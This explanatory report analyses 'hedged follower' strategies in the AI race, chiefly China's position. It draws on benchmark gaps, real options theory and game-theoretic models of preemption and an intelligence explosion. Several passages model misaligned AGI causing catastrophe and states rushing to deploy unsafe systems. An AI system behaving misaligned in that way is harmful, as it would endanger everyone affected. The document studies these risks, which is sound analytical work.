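# Hedged follower strategies in AI: staying near the frontier with the option to sprint toward AGI

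## What a hedged follower is, and where China stands at the end of 2026

A hedged follower is a state that stays close enough to the leaders in AI to start racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) later, but does not try to get there first. It pays for its own capable AI models, a stock of chips, and researchers who know how to train large systems, and its government can redirect all of these at short notice. It holds back the far larger sum that a bid for first place would take.

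China is the usual example of a hedged follower. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with the race to AGI and reports that four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) have announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year. Chinese companies have less money and fewer chips, and they compete more on efficiency, on winning users and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. This could be a hedge, a different plan altogether, or the best that a country short of chips can manage. These readings lead to quite different guesses about what China would do if AGI seemed near.

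*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that equals or outdoes people at most economically useful mental work. The definition doesn't settle how AGI would affect the balance of power. AGI might spread to every large country within a year, as a lot of software does, and leave the ranking of states roughly unchanged. Or it might be decisive, meaning that the state holding it would gain an advantage its rivals could not undo. A government would race today if it were sure AGI would be decisive and save its money if it were sure AGI would spread quickly, so hedging makes sense for a government that doesn't know which to expect.

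### Racing, copying, abstaining and hedging

A state that races now spends whatever it can on reaching AGI first, and accepts losing much of the money if AGI comes late or turns out to be an ordinary technology. A state that abstains builds no advanced AI and may restrict its use. A pure follower sits between them and pays only to copy and apply other people's advances. Pure following has become cheap because anyone can download a good model.

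Unlike a pure follower, a hedged follower keeps latent sprint capacity in reserve. This capacity consists of chips, electricity, researchers and state machinery that currently do other work or stand partly idle, but that the state could turn to a sprint, a sudden, concentrated national effort to reach or pass the leaders. The two kinds of follower can look the same from outside because both may have models a few months behind the best.

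An example from oil drilling shows the parts of a hedged follower strategy. Two companies lease neighbouring plots that may sit above a single reservoir. The first drills expensive test wells. The second pays rent, keeps a small crew, has an understanding with a rig supplier, and watches. Its rent and wages are the holding cost. If the first company hits a gusher, that is the trigger for the second to bring in rigs quickly. Doing so is the sprint, and the hurry makes it cost more than patient drilling would have. But if the plots share a reservoir, the first company's pumps will drain it, and after some date the second company will get no oil, however many rigs it brings in.

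Economists call the second company's position a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, once more is known. If the first company finds no oil, the second has saved a lot of money by not drilling. If the first company does find oil, the lease is worth its rent only when the second company can see the strike and get its rigs working before the reservoir is empty.

AI differs from an oil lease in two ways. A follower in AI can learn from the leader's products and publications, so some of the leader's spending lowers the follower's holding cost, whereas a neighbour's drilling doesn't lower an oil company's. An unused capacity to build AGI may also well alarm a rival state, which an idle lease would not do.

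### Models, weights, chips and copying

The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. A model consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Brookings notes, and most of the top American ones are not.

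Compute is the computing power available to train and run models. More compute has reliably produced better models, and having less of it is the Chinese companies' chief handicap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Distillation partly gets around the handicap. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, gaining some of the stronger model's ability at a small part of the original cost. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models on a large scale. Brookings considers distillation only part of the reason Chinese models do so well, because the same laboratories publish technical advances that American AI leaders recognise as real. The method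 also leaves a follower dependent on models it can query, which a leader can stop offering.

### How far behind China is

On 27 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The strongest Chinese model in the announcement was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 46. The best Chinese models with weights already available for download scored 32. The American lead grew in November, when Anthropic's newer model scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), 19 points more than Kimi's October score.

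Earlier in October, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, had put the gap at a much smaller 3 percent or so, the lowest on record, as China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the series is Bloomberg's own, and the gap it tracks had been shrinking for months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives 9 percent for May and 6 percent for June. On the same basis, Kimi K3.1 Pro's Artificial Analysis score was 21 percent below the leader's. That is seven times Bloomberg's figure, although the two independent measures were published within three weeks of each other.

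Some of the disagreement comes from a single model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, because China Daily and Artificial Analysis were evidently not measuring the same thing. China Daily ties the fall to 3 percent to the model's release in September. Artificial Analysis gave an October version a score of 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

The measured gap depends heavily on whether developers can see the questions in advance. Public test questions end up in training data, and developers tune their models to them. Models also approach the maximum score on old tests, so a much better model scores only slightly higher. Artificial Analysis built 60 percent of its new index on private questions or held-out answers, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points under the old version to 12 under the new one. The old version's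 results had also fluctuated. In September, the top American models scored 53 on it and the top Chinese models scored 44, according to an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code.

Secrecy can't explain all of it, because the new index also contains different tasks. The gap was widest on a set of very hard expert questions (68 percent for the leader, 37 for Kimi K3.1 Pro) and on scientific research tasks that a model must complete on its own (63 against 34). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the coding tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

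The gap between American and Chinese models is similarly uneven on other tests. It looks small when people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March scores of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba, and on that chess-style scale a 54-point lead means winning about 58 percent of the votes. The gap is far larger on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of professional tax work, where the best American model passed 10.8 percent of attempts and the best Chinese model 1.6 percent. That result shouldn't be given too much weight, because Surge AI sells data to AI developers and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed only 4.8 percent. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had similarly mixed results within one summer. It beat the leading American models in tests of building web pages, as Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be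 next* (2026) reported. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

For a strategist, the gap is more useful in months. It can be measured by matching a Chinese model with the American model that performed about as well and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI, a research group, has done this back to 2023 using an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI did it for DeepSeek V4 in the spring, using nine benchmarks, two of which the developer could not have trained on. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports UK AISI's results for two open Chinese models on 70 narrow cyber tests. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the figures are the institute's. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, gave China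 Daily his own judgement of the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a widening lag, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

| Source | Date | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
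| UK AISI, in Clark | July 2026 | Narrow cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | October 2026 | Expert judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Press analysis | May reach 9 months |

A lag in months does not convert neatly into a lag in capability. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its capability index. But it also estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The likely explanation is that the frontier had sped up or had just jumped. Either way, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. If capability is what wins wars or speeds up research, the lag in months understates the follower's disadvantage.

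Hard and private tests seem the better guide for a state weighing a sprint, because it would need models that can carry out long research tasks rather than ones people enjoy talking to. Based on such tests, four to nine months is a fair estimate of the lag between released models in 2026, though the low end is in doubt after November.

The leading American laboratories hold stronger models than any they have put on sale, so every figure above understates the true gap. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring of 2026, estimates the difference this makes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had just edged past Claude Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, two months after Opus came out. But Anthropic already had a better model, Mythos, running internally in February, and Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Counting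 Mythos raised the poster's estimate of the gap from under two months to about six. This is only one person's estimate, and the hidden part of the gap changes with every release. The difference in release delays may well last, though, because a company that is behind has more reason to publish quickly than one that is ahead.

### Who else could hold the option

Europe's models are close enough to the frontier for it to be a hedged follower, but it lacks nearly everything it would need to sprint. Negele and colleagues estimate that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025, a gap similar to China's. But Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, its start-ups attract a small share of AI funding, few of the best researchers work there, and electricity costs much more than in the United States. Brussels and the national governments share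 decisions, whereas Negele and colleagues describe China's decision-making as centralised.

Smaller states are further from being hedged followers. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf monarchies each have some of what a sprint requires, such as researchers, chip factories, capital or cheap energy. They would have to get the rest from abroad, in many cases from the United States, which could refuse just when they wanted to sprint. Downloading a Chinese open-weight model does not help much, because it gives a country current capability but not the means to develop more advanced models.

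### Three views of China's position

That leaves China as the only plausible large hedged follower, and analysts disagree about whether its position is strong. Some argue that waiting near the frontier is a good strategy because nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what it will be worth, the leader's spending makes following cheaper, and a large industrial state can move fast once those questions are settled.

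Opponents reply that a follower would start its sprint too late. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems, each advance might speed up the next (an intelligence explosion), and a country six months behind could then be missing more progress than was made in all the years before. A country that decides to sprint also can't immediately get the chips it failed to build or buy earlier.

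A third group doubts that China is hedging at all. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* says China is making narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products, on the theory that models fitted to particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm. Competition among these companies can keep China near the frontier even if no one in government has chosen to hedge. Some of them may instead be racing for AGI as hard as their chips permit. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to a general lack of interest in AGI in China.

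These views differ on facts as much as on strategy. It is disputed whether China could gather enough compute within the months a sprint would allow, and whether its government could pull researchers out of rival companies and get useful work from them. Another open question is whether signs that AI is becoming decisive would appear in public early enough to act on, since the strongest models sit unreleased inside American laboratories. It is also unclear whether officials in Washington would see chips and laboratories that China had not yet turned to a race as insurance or as the start of a race.

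## The case for waiting near the frontier

The argument for hedging begins with a standard result about large investments. Even when a project is worth more than it costs, delaying it can be better. Suppose a government can build something for 100 and expects it to be worth 110. Within a year it will learn whether the value is 160 or 60, which it considers equally likely. Building now brings an average gain of 10. If the government waits, it builds only if the value is 160, so it has a 50 percent chance of gaining 60 and otherwise spends nothing. Its average gain is then 30, or about 29 after discounting a year's delay at 4 percent.

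The result depends on irreversibility, uncertainty and learning. If the government could get its 100 back, it would lose nothing by building at once and pulling out after bad news. If it already knew the value, it would have no reason to wait. If it learned nothing during the year, it would face the same bet twelve months later.

A race for AGI fits these conditions fairly well. Nobody knows what AGI will be worth to the state that gets it, and each generation of models gives governments more evidence. Much of the spending is also unrecoverable, such as the electricity and salaries that go into a training run. Hardware is a partial exception. Chips bought for a race can serve ordinary customers if AGI turns out to be far off, although they lose value quickly as better ones appear. So a country with a large home market for AI services has somewhat less to gain from waiting than the theory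 implies.

Waiting resolves only some uncertainty. Murto, an economist who works on irreversible investment, distinguishes uncertainty that an investor can resolve by watching from uncertainty that remains during passive waiting. By watching American laboratories, China can learn how capable very large models become, but not whether its own engineers could keep many thousands of Chinese-made chips working together on one training run. A hedged follower finds that out by training large models itself, which is a good reason to pay the holding cost instead of just downloading other people's work.

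### The Dixit-Pindyck rule

Real options theory includes a rule for how long to wait. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived the best time to make an irreversible investment whose benefits and cost both change at random, and they rejected the usual advice to invest as soon as benefits exceed costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard textbook treatment, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, in 1994. For a project with a fixed cost, their rule is to invest once its value reaches

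V* = I × β / (β − 1)

Here I is the cost of the investment, V is the current estimate of what the finished project is worth, and V* is the level of V at which the investor should stop waiting. The number β is always above 1 when delay has a cost, so V* is always higher than I. Its formula is

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

The interest rate is r. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V, a measure of how widely the estimate swings. The value lost each year by waiting, as a share of V, is δ. For the owner of an undeveloped oil field, δ is the profit forgone on oil still in the ground. For a state without AGI, it would include lost revenue, research that AGI would have done, and any advantage a rival gained.

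The rule comes from comparing the option the investor holds before investing with the project it owns afterwards. The option is worth A·V^β, where A is a constant and β solves ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0, which ensures that the option earns the interest rate while the investor holds it. The project is worth V − I, net of the cost. At V* the two must be worth the same, so A·(V*)^β = V* − I. Their values must also increase with V at the same rate, so β·A·(V*)^(β−1) = 1, because otherwise the investor could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Eliminating A from these two equations gives the rule.

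With an interest rate of 4 percent, the thresholds come out as follows.

| Volatility (σ) | Value lost by waiting (δ) | β | Invest when the project is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 times its cost |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.7 times its cost |
| 20% | 12% | 5.37 | 1.2 times its cost |
| 40% | 12% | 2.22 | 1.8 times its cost |

Doubling the volatility raises the threshold from 2 times cost to about 3.7. Wider swings make the good outcomes better, while the worst outcome for someone who hasn't invested is still to walk away. Raising δ from 4 to 12 percent at 20 percent volatility lowers the threshold to about 1.2, close to the simple rule of investing when benefits exceed costs.

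Much of the disagreement about hedging in AI is about σ and δ. People who favour waiting think that the value of AGI is wildly uncertain and that a year's delay sacrifices little, because advances soon spread, while people who favour racing think a year's delay could sacrifice nearly everything. Nobody can infer either number from market prices. It seems clear that σ is large, since serious people expect anything from useful software to permanent military dominance. A hedged follower keeps δ lower than an abstainer would, because it already uses good models and gives up only the difference between those and the best.

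The rule overstates the value of waiting, though, because it treats the option as free to hold and permanent. A state that follows in AI has to pay for laboratories and chips every year, and it may lose the option if a rival reaches AGI first.

### Racing, hedging and following compared

This hypothetical example includes both the holding cost and the chance of losing. A government thinks AI may be decisive and can choose from three strategies.

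An actor has three options. Racing now costs 100 and, if AI is decisive, wins the contest half the time. Hedging has a holding cost of 15, plus 120 for a sprint if AI proves decisive, and the sprint succeeds with probability q. Being a pure follower costs nothing extra but always loses a decisive contest. Winning such a contest is worth 400, and losing it costs 200. If AI is not decisive, the racer gets 60 from its investment and either kind of follower gets 50.

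| Strategy | Net result if AI is decisive | Net result if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Race now | 0 | −40 |
| Hedge | 600q − 335 | 35 |
| Pure follower | −200 | 50 |

The racer breaks even in a decisive contest because it gains 400 half the time, loses 200 half the time and spends 100. The hedger's result in the same contest is 400q − 200(1 − q) − 135, which simplifies to the entry in the table.

The best choice depends on q and on how likely AI is to be decisive. If that likelihood is 0.2, racing averages −32 and pure following averages 0, so the hedge is best if it beats pure following, which happens when q is above about 0.33. At 0.5, racing is the stronger alternative (−20 against −75 for pure following), and the hedge is best when q is above about 0.43. At 0.8, the hedge is best when q is above about 0.53.

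If AI is as likely as not to be decisive, a government can rationally prefer a late sprint that is less likely to succeed than an early race, because waiting leaves it 75 better off than racing if AI isn't decisive. This advantage matters less as decisive AI becomes more likely. Once the probability passes about 0.68, the late sprint has to be more likely to succeed than the early race, which is hard for a latecomer to achieve unless it benefits heavily from the leader's work. Hedging therefore suits a government that is really unsure whether AI will be decisive, since one that has become convinced it will be should usually already be racing.

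In the calculations so far, the hedger always learns in time that AI is decisive. Let d be the chance that the evidence arrives early enough for a sprint. If it comes too late, the government loses the contest and has still paid the holding cost, for a result of −215. At a likelihood of 0.5 and a q of 0.6, the hedge averages 120d − 90. With certain warning this is 30, comfortably the best of the three strategies. It falls below the racer's −20 once d drops under about 0.58, so even a hedger with a fairly good sprint needs better than even odds of timely warning to do better than the racer.

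In this example, the holding cost matters much less than the warning. With the same numbers and certain warning, the holding cost could rise from 15 to 65 before racing became the better choice, so even a long wait can be worthwhile if it ends with a warning.

A 50% chance of winning an early race is a generous assumption for a country short of chips. If the chance is only 30% and the odds of decisive AI are even, racing averages −80, slightly worse than pure following, and the hedge is best for any q above 0.25. This may be the most persuasive version of the argument for China, since a state that would probably lose an immediate race gives up little by not entering it. But the chip shortage would presumably persist until the sprint, lowering q too. The argument works only if China expects its chances to improve, for instance because its own chip industry is catching up.

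### What a rival does to the value of waiting

In 2022 the economists Gries and Naudé applied this kind of reasoning to AGI itself. According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, they model developing AGI as an irreversible investment under uncertainty and look for the best time for a single representative actor to make it. This is a natural way to study whether humanity as a whole should hurry, but with only one actor, the model leaves out governments' worry that a rival will develop AGI first if they wait.

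*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) adds a second actor. Two firms can each pay a one-time fixed sum to start researching the same invention. Once a firm starts, it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and the first to make it gets a patent that leaves the other with nothing. The patent's value changes randomly over time, as V does in the Dixit-Pindyck rule. A firm that waits learns more about what the patent is worth but may lose it to the other firm.

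One possible outcome is preemption, where a firm acts early because a rival who acts first would take most of the prize. Each firm wants to invest just before the other, so one starts well before it would have without a rival, and the other follows later. In the extreme case where discovery comes almost immediately after investment, Weeds finds that the leader starts as soon as the prize covers the cost, so the fear of coming second eliminates the whole value of waiting.

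More surprisingly, both firms may instead hold back, and for longer than a firm with no rival would. Once one firm starts its research, the prize might disappear at any moment, so the rival's option is worth less and the rival joins in sooner. The leader has then paid for a short head start and set off an expensive race. If both firms foresee this, they may prefer to wait until the prize is very valuable. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until somebody breaks away near the end. When the race does start, both firms invest at once, and a long quiet period ends in a burst of research.

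Mutual delay is more likely when the value of the prize is more volatile and when each firm's yearly chance of success is lower. Both conditions arguably held for AGI when it looked decades away, but the second has become less true as models have improved. American companies have not held back, so the useful part of the model for a hedged follower is the case where a rival has already started.

Such a firm still has something to gain by waiting, because the leader may go for years without success. In Weeds' model, the follower adds the leader's yearly chance of success to the interest rate. With an interest rate of 4 percent, volatility of 20 percent and a prize with no upward trend, a firm without a rival would wait until its project was worth twice its cost. If each side's research succeeds at a rate of 10 percent a year, the follower's threshold drops to about 1.5 times cost, and at 50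 percent a year it drops to about 1.2 times. The value of the follower's project here already allows for the chance that the leader wins. So a follower doesn't have to invest as soon as the leader does, but it should be less willing to wait as success looks closer.

Weeds strongly favors followers by assuming that if the leader hasn't succeeded by the time the follower invests, the two are equally likely to succeed from then on, so the leader's extra years of work give it no advantage. Weeds notes that if research improved with cumulative spending, the leader would have a permanent advantage and the pressure to preempt would grow. AI fits that description in some respects, since a laboratory's experience and revenue both help it build the next model. Tan goes much further and argues that the value of waiting is effectively zero in a winner-takes-all race to AGI.

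Another of Weeds' extensions favours the follower. If information leaks between firms, a firm's chances improve when its rival invests, so it gains by letting the rival go first. This also describes AI well. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing power, which suggests that leakage has offset much of the leader's accumulated advantage. That may change if the leading laboratories keep more of their strongest models to themselves.

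### The falling cost of catching up

Waiting also makes any given level of AI cheaper to reach. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI article, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer 75 percent of the questions on a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well at 0.04 cents a question.

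A follower can get much of the savings from waiting while staying only slightly behind the frontier, because costs fall fastest at first. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score drops by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. If the initial pace held, a user who waited six months would pay about 12 percent of the original price.

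The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses over 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models and finds a much slower decline, with quality-adjusted prices falling by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and customers pay for every word.

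Some of the gap between 13-fold and twofold comes from measuring different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. The faster estimates are more relevant to a state that wants to match a known capability at the lowest cost. But both sets of estimates depend on benchmarks. When Zhu removed tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated yearly price change shifted by two-thirds of the original fall. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, also noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall could be a subsidy. A follower that buys access to a model benefits from the subsidy, but it can't build its own model at the subsidised price.

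All these figures are for running models. A sprint also requires training them, and the reported savings there are smaller. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. A forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a much higher rate, but a commenter there gives several reasons to think it too high. Even at the lower rate, a training programme that costs 100 today would cost about 33 next year and 11 the year after.

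That saving applies to a fixed target, but the frontier keeps moving. Since September 2024, models that reason at length before answering have improved more than twice as fast on Epoch AI's capability index as models that don't. The leaders' costs are rising too. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which puts the growth at about fourfold a year.

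Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the leader's development budget grows fourfold a year and the cost of developing any given model falls by two-thirds each year. The leader spent a quarter of its present budget last year, and repeating that work now costs a third of what it cost then. A follower can therefore stay a year behind for a twelfth of the leader's current budget, or six months behind for about 29 percent of it. Discounts this large explain how a poorer country can remain near the frontier.

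But the discount depends on how far behind the follower stays, and waiting longer doesn't increase it. If the leader's budget quadruples, so does the cost of staying a year behind it. The calculation probably overstates the growth, because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving its customers. Even so, a hedged follower's option to sprint becomes more expensive to keep every year that the value of AGI stays uncertain, unless the leaders slow down.

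The falling cost of a given capability therefore helps a follower most if AI becomes decisive once it reaches a certain level. Suppose a country mainly needed AI that could find and repair the weaknesses in its computer networks. Waiting a few months would make that ability more affordable, even if the leader had moved on to something better. Cheap access to last year's best model is worth much less if a country needs better AI than its opponent has. Cyber defence might fit either case, depending on whether a defender with older AI can hold off an attacker with newer AI.

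### Who argues for waiting

*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives one of the fuller statements of the case, though it never uses the language of options. Graylin, drawing on 35 years of building technology businesses in China for American companies, argues that Washington is wrong to treat AI as a race with a finish line, where whoever crosses first stays ahead for good. Graylin expects rivals to copy AGI just as they copied earlier advances such as nuclear weapons, on which the American monopoly lasted four years.

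Graylin also points out that new models take a long time to put to use. Accreditation for the most sensitive American military work can take over a year, and reports suggest that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. If so, a laboratory's lead of a few months needn't become a military lead of the same length. This supports waiting, because a follower has until its rival uses a new capability to catch up, not just until the rival builds it. The argument is weaker for cyber operations, where an agency could put a new model to work much sooner. A government that believed it had decisive AI would also probably rewrite its accreditation rules.

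Graylin compares the choices facing the United States and China to the stag hunt from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In this analogy, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligent AI, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI into factories, hospitals and other countries' computer systems. The analogy assumes that nobody can catch the stag alone, but whether one country can build decisive AI by itself is disputed. If one can, China needs a way to join the stag hunt late. Graylin comes close to describing one, noting that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely but that the state can still direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake.

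Graylin infers China's approach from what its companies build and sell, and quotes no official in Beijing describing a policy of keeping an option open. The essay is better evidence that waiting makes sense than that anyone in the Chinese government chose to wait for this reason.

Graylin's argument also supports becoming a pure follower, which is a somewhat different strategy from hedging. If leads in AI never last, there will be no decisive contest, and a country could save money by giving up the hedge. Hedging is for people who think Graylin is probably right but might be wrong. In the invented example, with a q of 0.6 and certain warning, the hedge is worth its holding cost unless a government is at least about 94 percent sure that AI won't be decisive.

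## The case that a late sprint comes too late

A follower's option to sprint toward AGI could become worthless before it is used. The first state to deploy AGI might capture all the benefits, leaving nothing to sprint for. Or the leader's advantage might compound until a gap of a few months had become too wide to close. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and each result depends on an assumption that nobody can yet check.

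### If the first to deploy takes everything

The starkest version is Tan's preemption game, which dates from December 2025, with a revision in May 2026. Two equally matched states can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its operators intend, and it is then worth V. The state that deployed it (the leader) gets a share 1 − S of that value and the other state (the follower) gets S. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned and causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The average payoffs are

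Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state would rather go first whenever L is larger than F. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Setting L equal to F leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I, and the value of AGI at which each state would sooner deploy than let the other do so is

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If I is 1, π is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing, the threshold is 2. Suppose AGI is worth 6 and a catastrophe means a loss of 10. Deploying first then loses 3 on average, and coming second loses 5. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the average losses are 48 and 50. Going first is better by 2 however bad the catastrophe, although both states would do better if nobody deployed.

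In the milder case, a state with no rival that compared its own expected gains and losses would wait until AGI was worth 12. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 2 to 12, the "suicide region", because states in it deploy at an expected loss. The region widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first normally survives, so more destructive weapons give it more reason to refrain, whereas refraining from deploying AGI gives no protection against a rival's AGI.

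The pressure is even greater if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10, a government that estimates its own chance of building aligned AGI at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to it, to keep the rival from deploying first.

For a hedged follower, the option to sprint therefore expires when the leader deploys. The follower would have to see the trigger, complete its sprint and be ready to deploy before then. The leader's caution might give it some extra time. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, and a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take that time. But a sprint that was going well would remove the leader's reason to wait. Tan also expects that a lagging state might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it learned that its rival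 was nearly ready. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also models two competing states, describes a similar asymmetry, in which the frontrunner can pause from a position of strength while the laggard is tempted to cut corners.

### How much the follower would keep

Tan's result depends on S, the share of the value the follower keeps, being close to zero. With the same cost and the same chance of alignment, the threshold is 2 when the follower keeps nothing, 4 when it keeps 25 percent and 10 when it keeps 40 percent. If the two sides share equally, there is no threshold, and neither gains by rushing. Tan sets S near zero on the assumption, which may be right, that AGI would let its first owner dominate every field from research to warfare.

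*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, gives some reasons to doubt that a late sprint would come too late. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. The AGI would need to do specific valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and the conversion might sometimes fail. CNAS also advises the American government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first, which makes sense only if the second state could still gain something worthwhile.

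S can include what a follower gains from a successful late sprint. If a follower has a 50 percent chance of sprinting to an equal share after the leader deploys, it can expect a quarter of the value, before subtracting the cost of the sprint. That alone doubles the threshold from 2 to 4. Tan's model gets its most alarming results by assuming that late sprints fail, so it can't be used to prove that they fail.

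Older preemption models, including Weeds', leave the second mover more to gain than Tan's game does. In the market-entry example in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014), the first firm has the market to itself only until the second invests. In *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019), the second firm also gains information and pays lower costs. Tan's game ends at the first deployment, so the follower has no later move. Tan says the paper doesn't put a value on the option to wait and leaves that question for future research.

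The model is also about deployment. A hedged follower's main decision comes much earlier, when neither side has an AGI to deploy and the follower must choose whether to pay for a sprint. A government could accept everything in Tan's paper about the last weeks of a race and still think it sensible to hold off on large spending for several years before that.

The catastrophe term cancels only because each state compares deploying with letting its rival deploy at the same moment and at the same risk. If the alternative were that nobody deployed, the catastrophe would count in full. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which each competitor can stop, and in which the danger comes from pushing the technology forward. When the risk is high compared with the profit from continuing, each wants to stop if the other does. If they can see each other's decisions immediately,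 every equilibrium ends with both stopping by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will notice and follow. If news of a stop travels slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, likewise finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan answers that this describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each side has to assume the other will keep accelerating. Which description fits the United States and China depends a good deal on what each can see of the other's laboratories. If the shared danger does hold the leader back, the leader will deploy later and the follower will keep its option to sprint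 for longer.

Competition to move first also reduces the gain from preempting. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) recounts a classic result by Fudenberg and Tirole, in which two firms each try to move first, and so move earlier and earlier until the leader's advantage is gone and both expect only the follower's payoff. The same holds in Tan's numbers, where leader and follower both expect to lose 5 at the threshold of 2 with a catastrophe cost of 10.

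### How a lead of a few months could grow

A more serious objection to hedging is that an intelligence explosion would put followers much further behind, even if the prize didn't vanish overnight. If progress became ten times as fast, a country six months behind would be missing the equivalent of five years of advances at today's pace.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers such an acceleration possible. It cites estimates of the returns to extra research effort in three areas of AI research. A figure above 1 means that progress would speed up once AI does all the research, and the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

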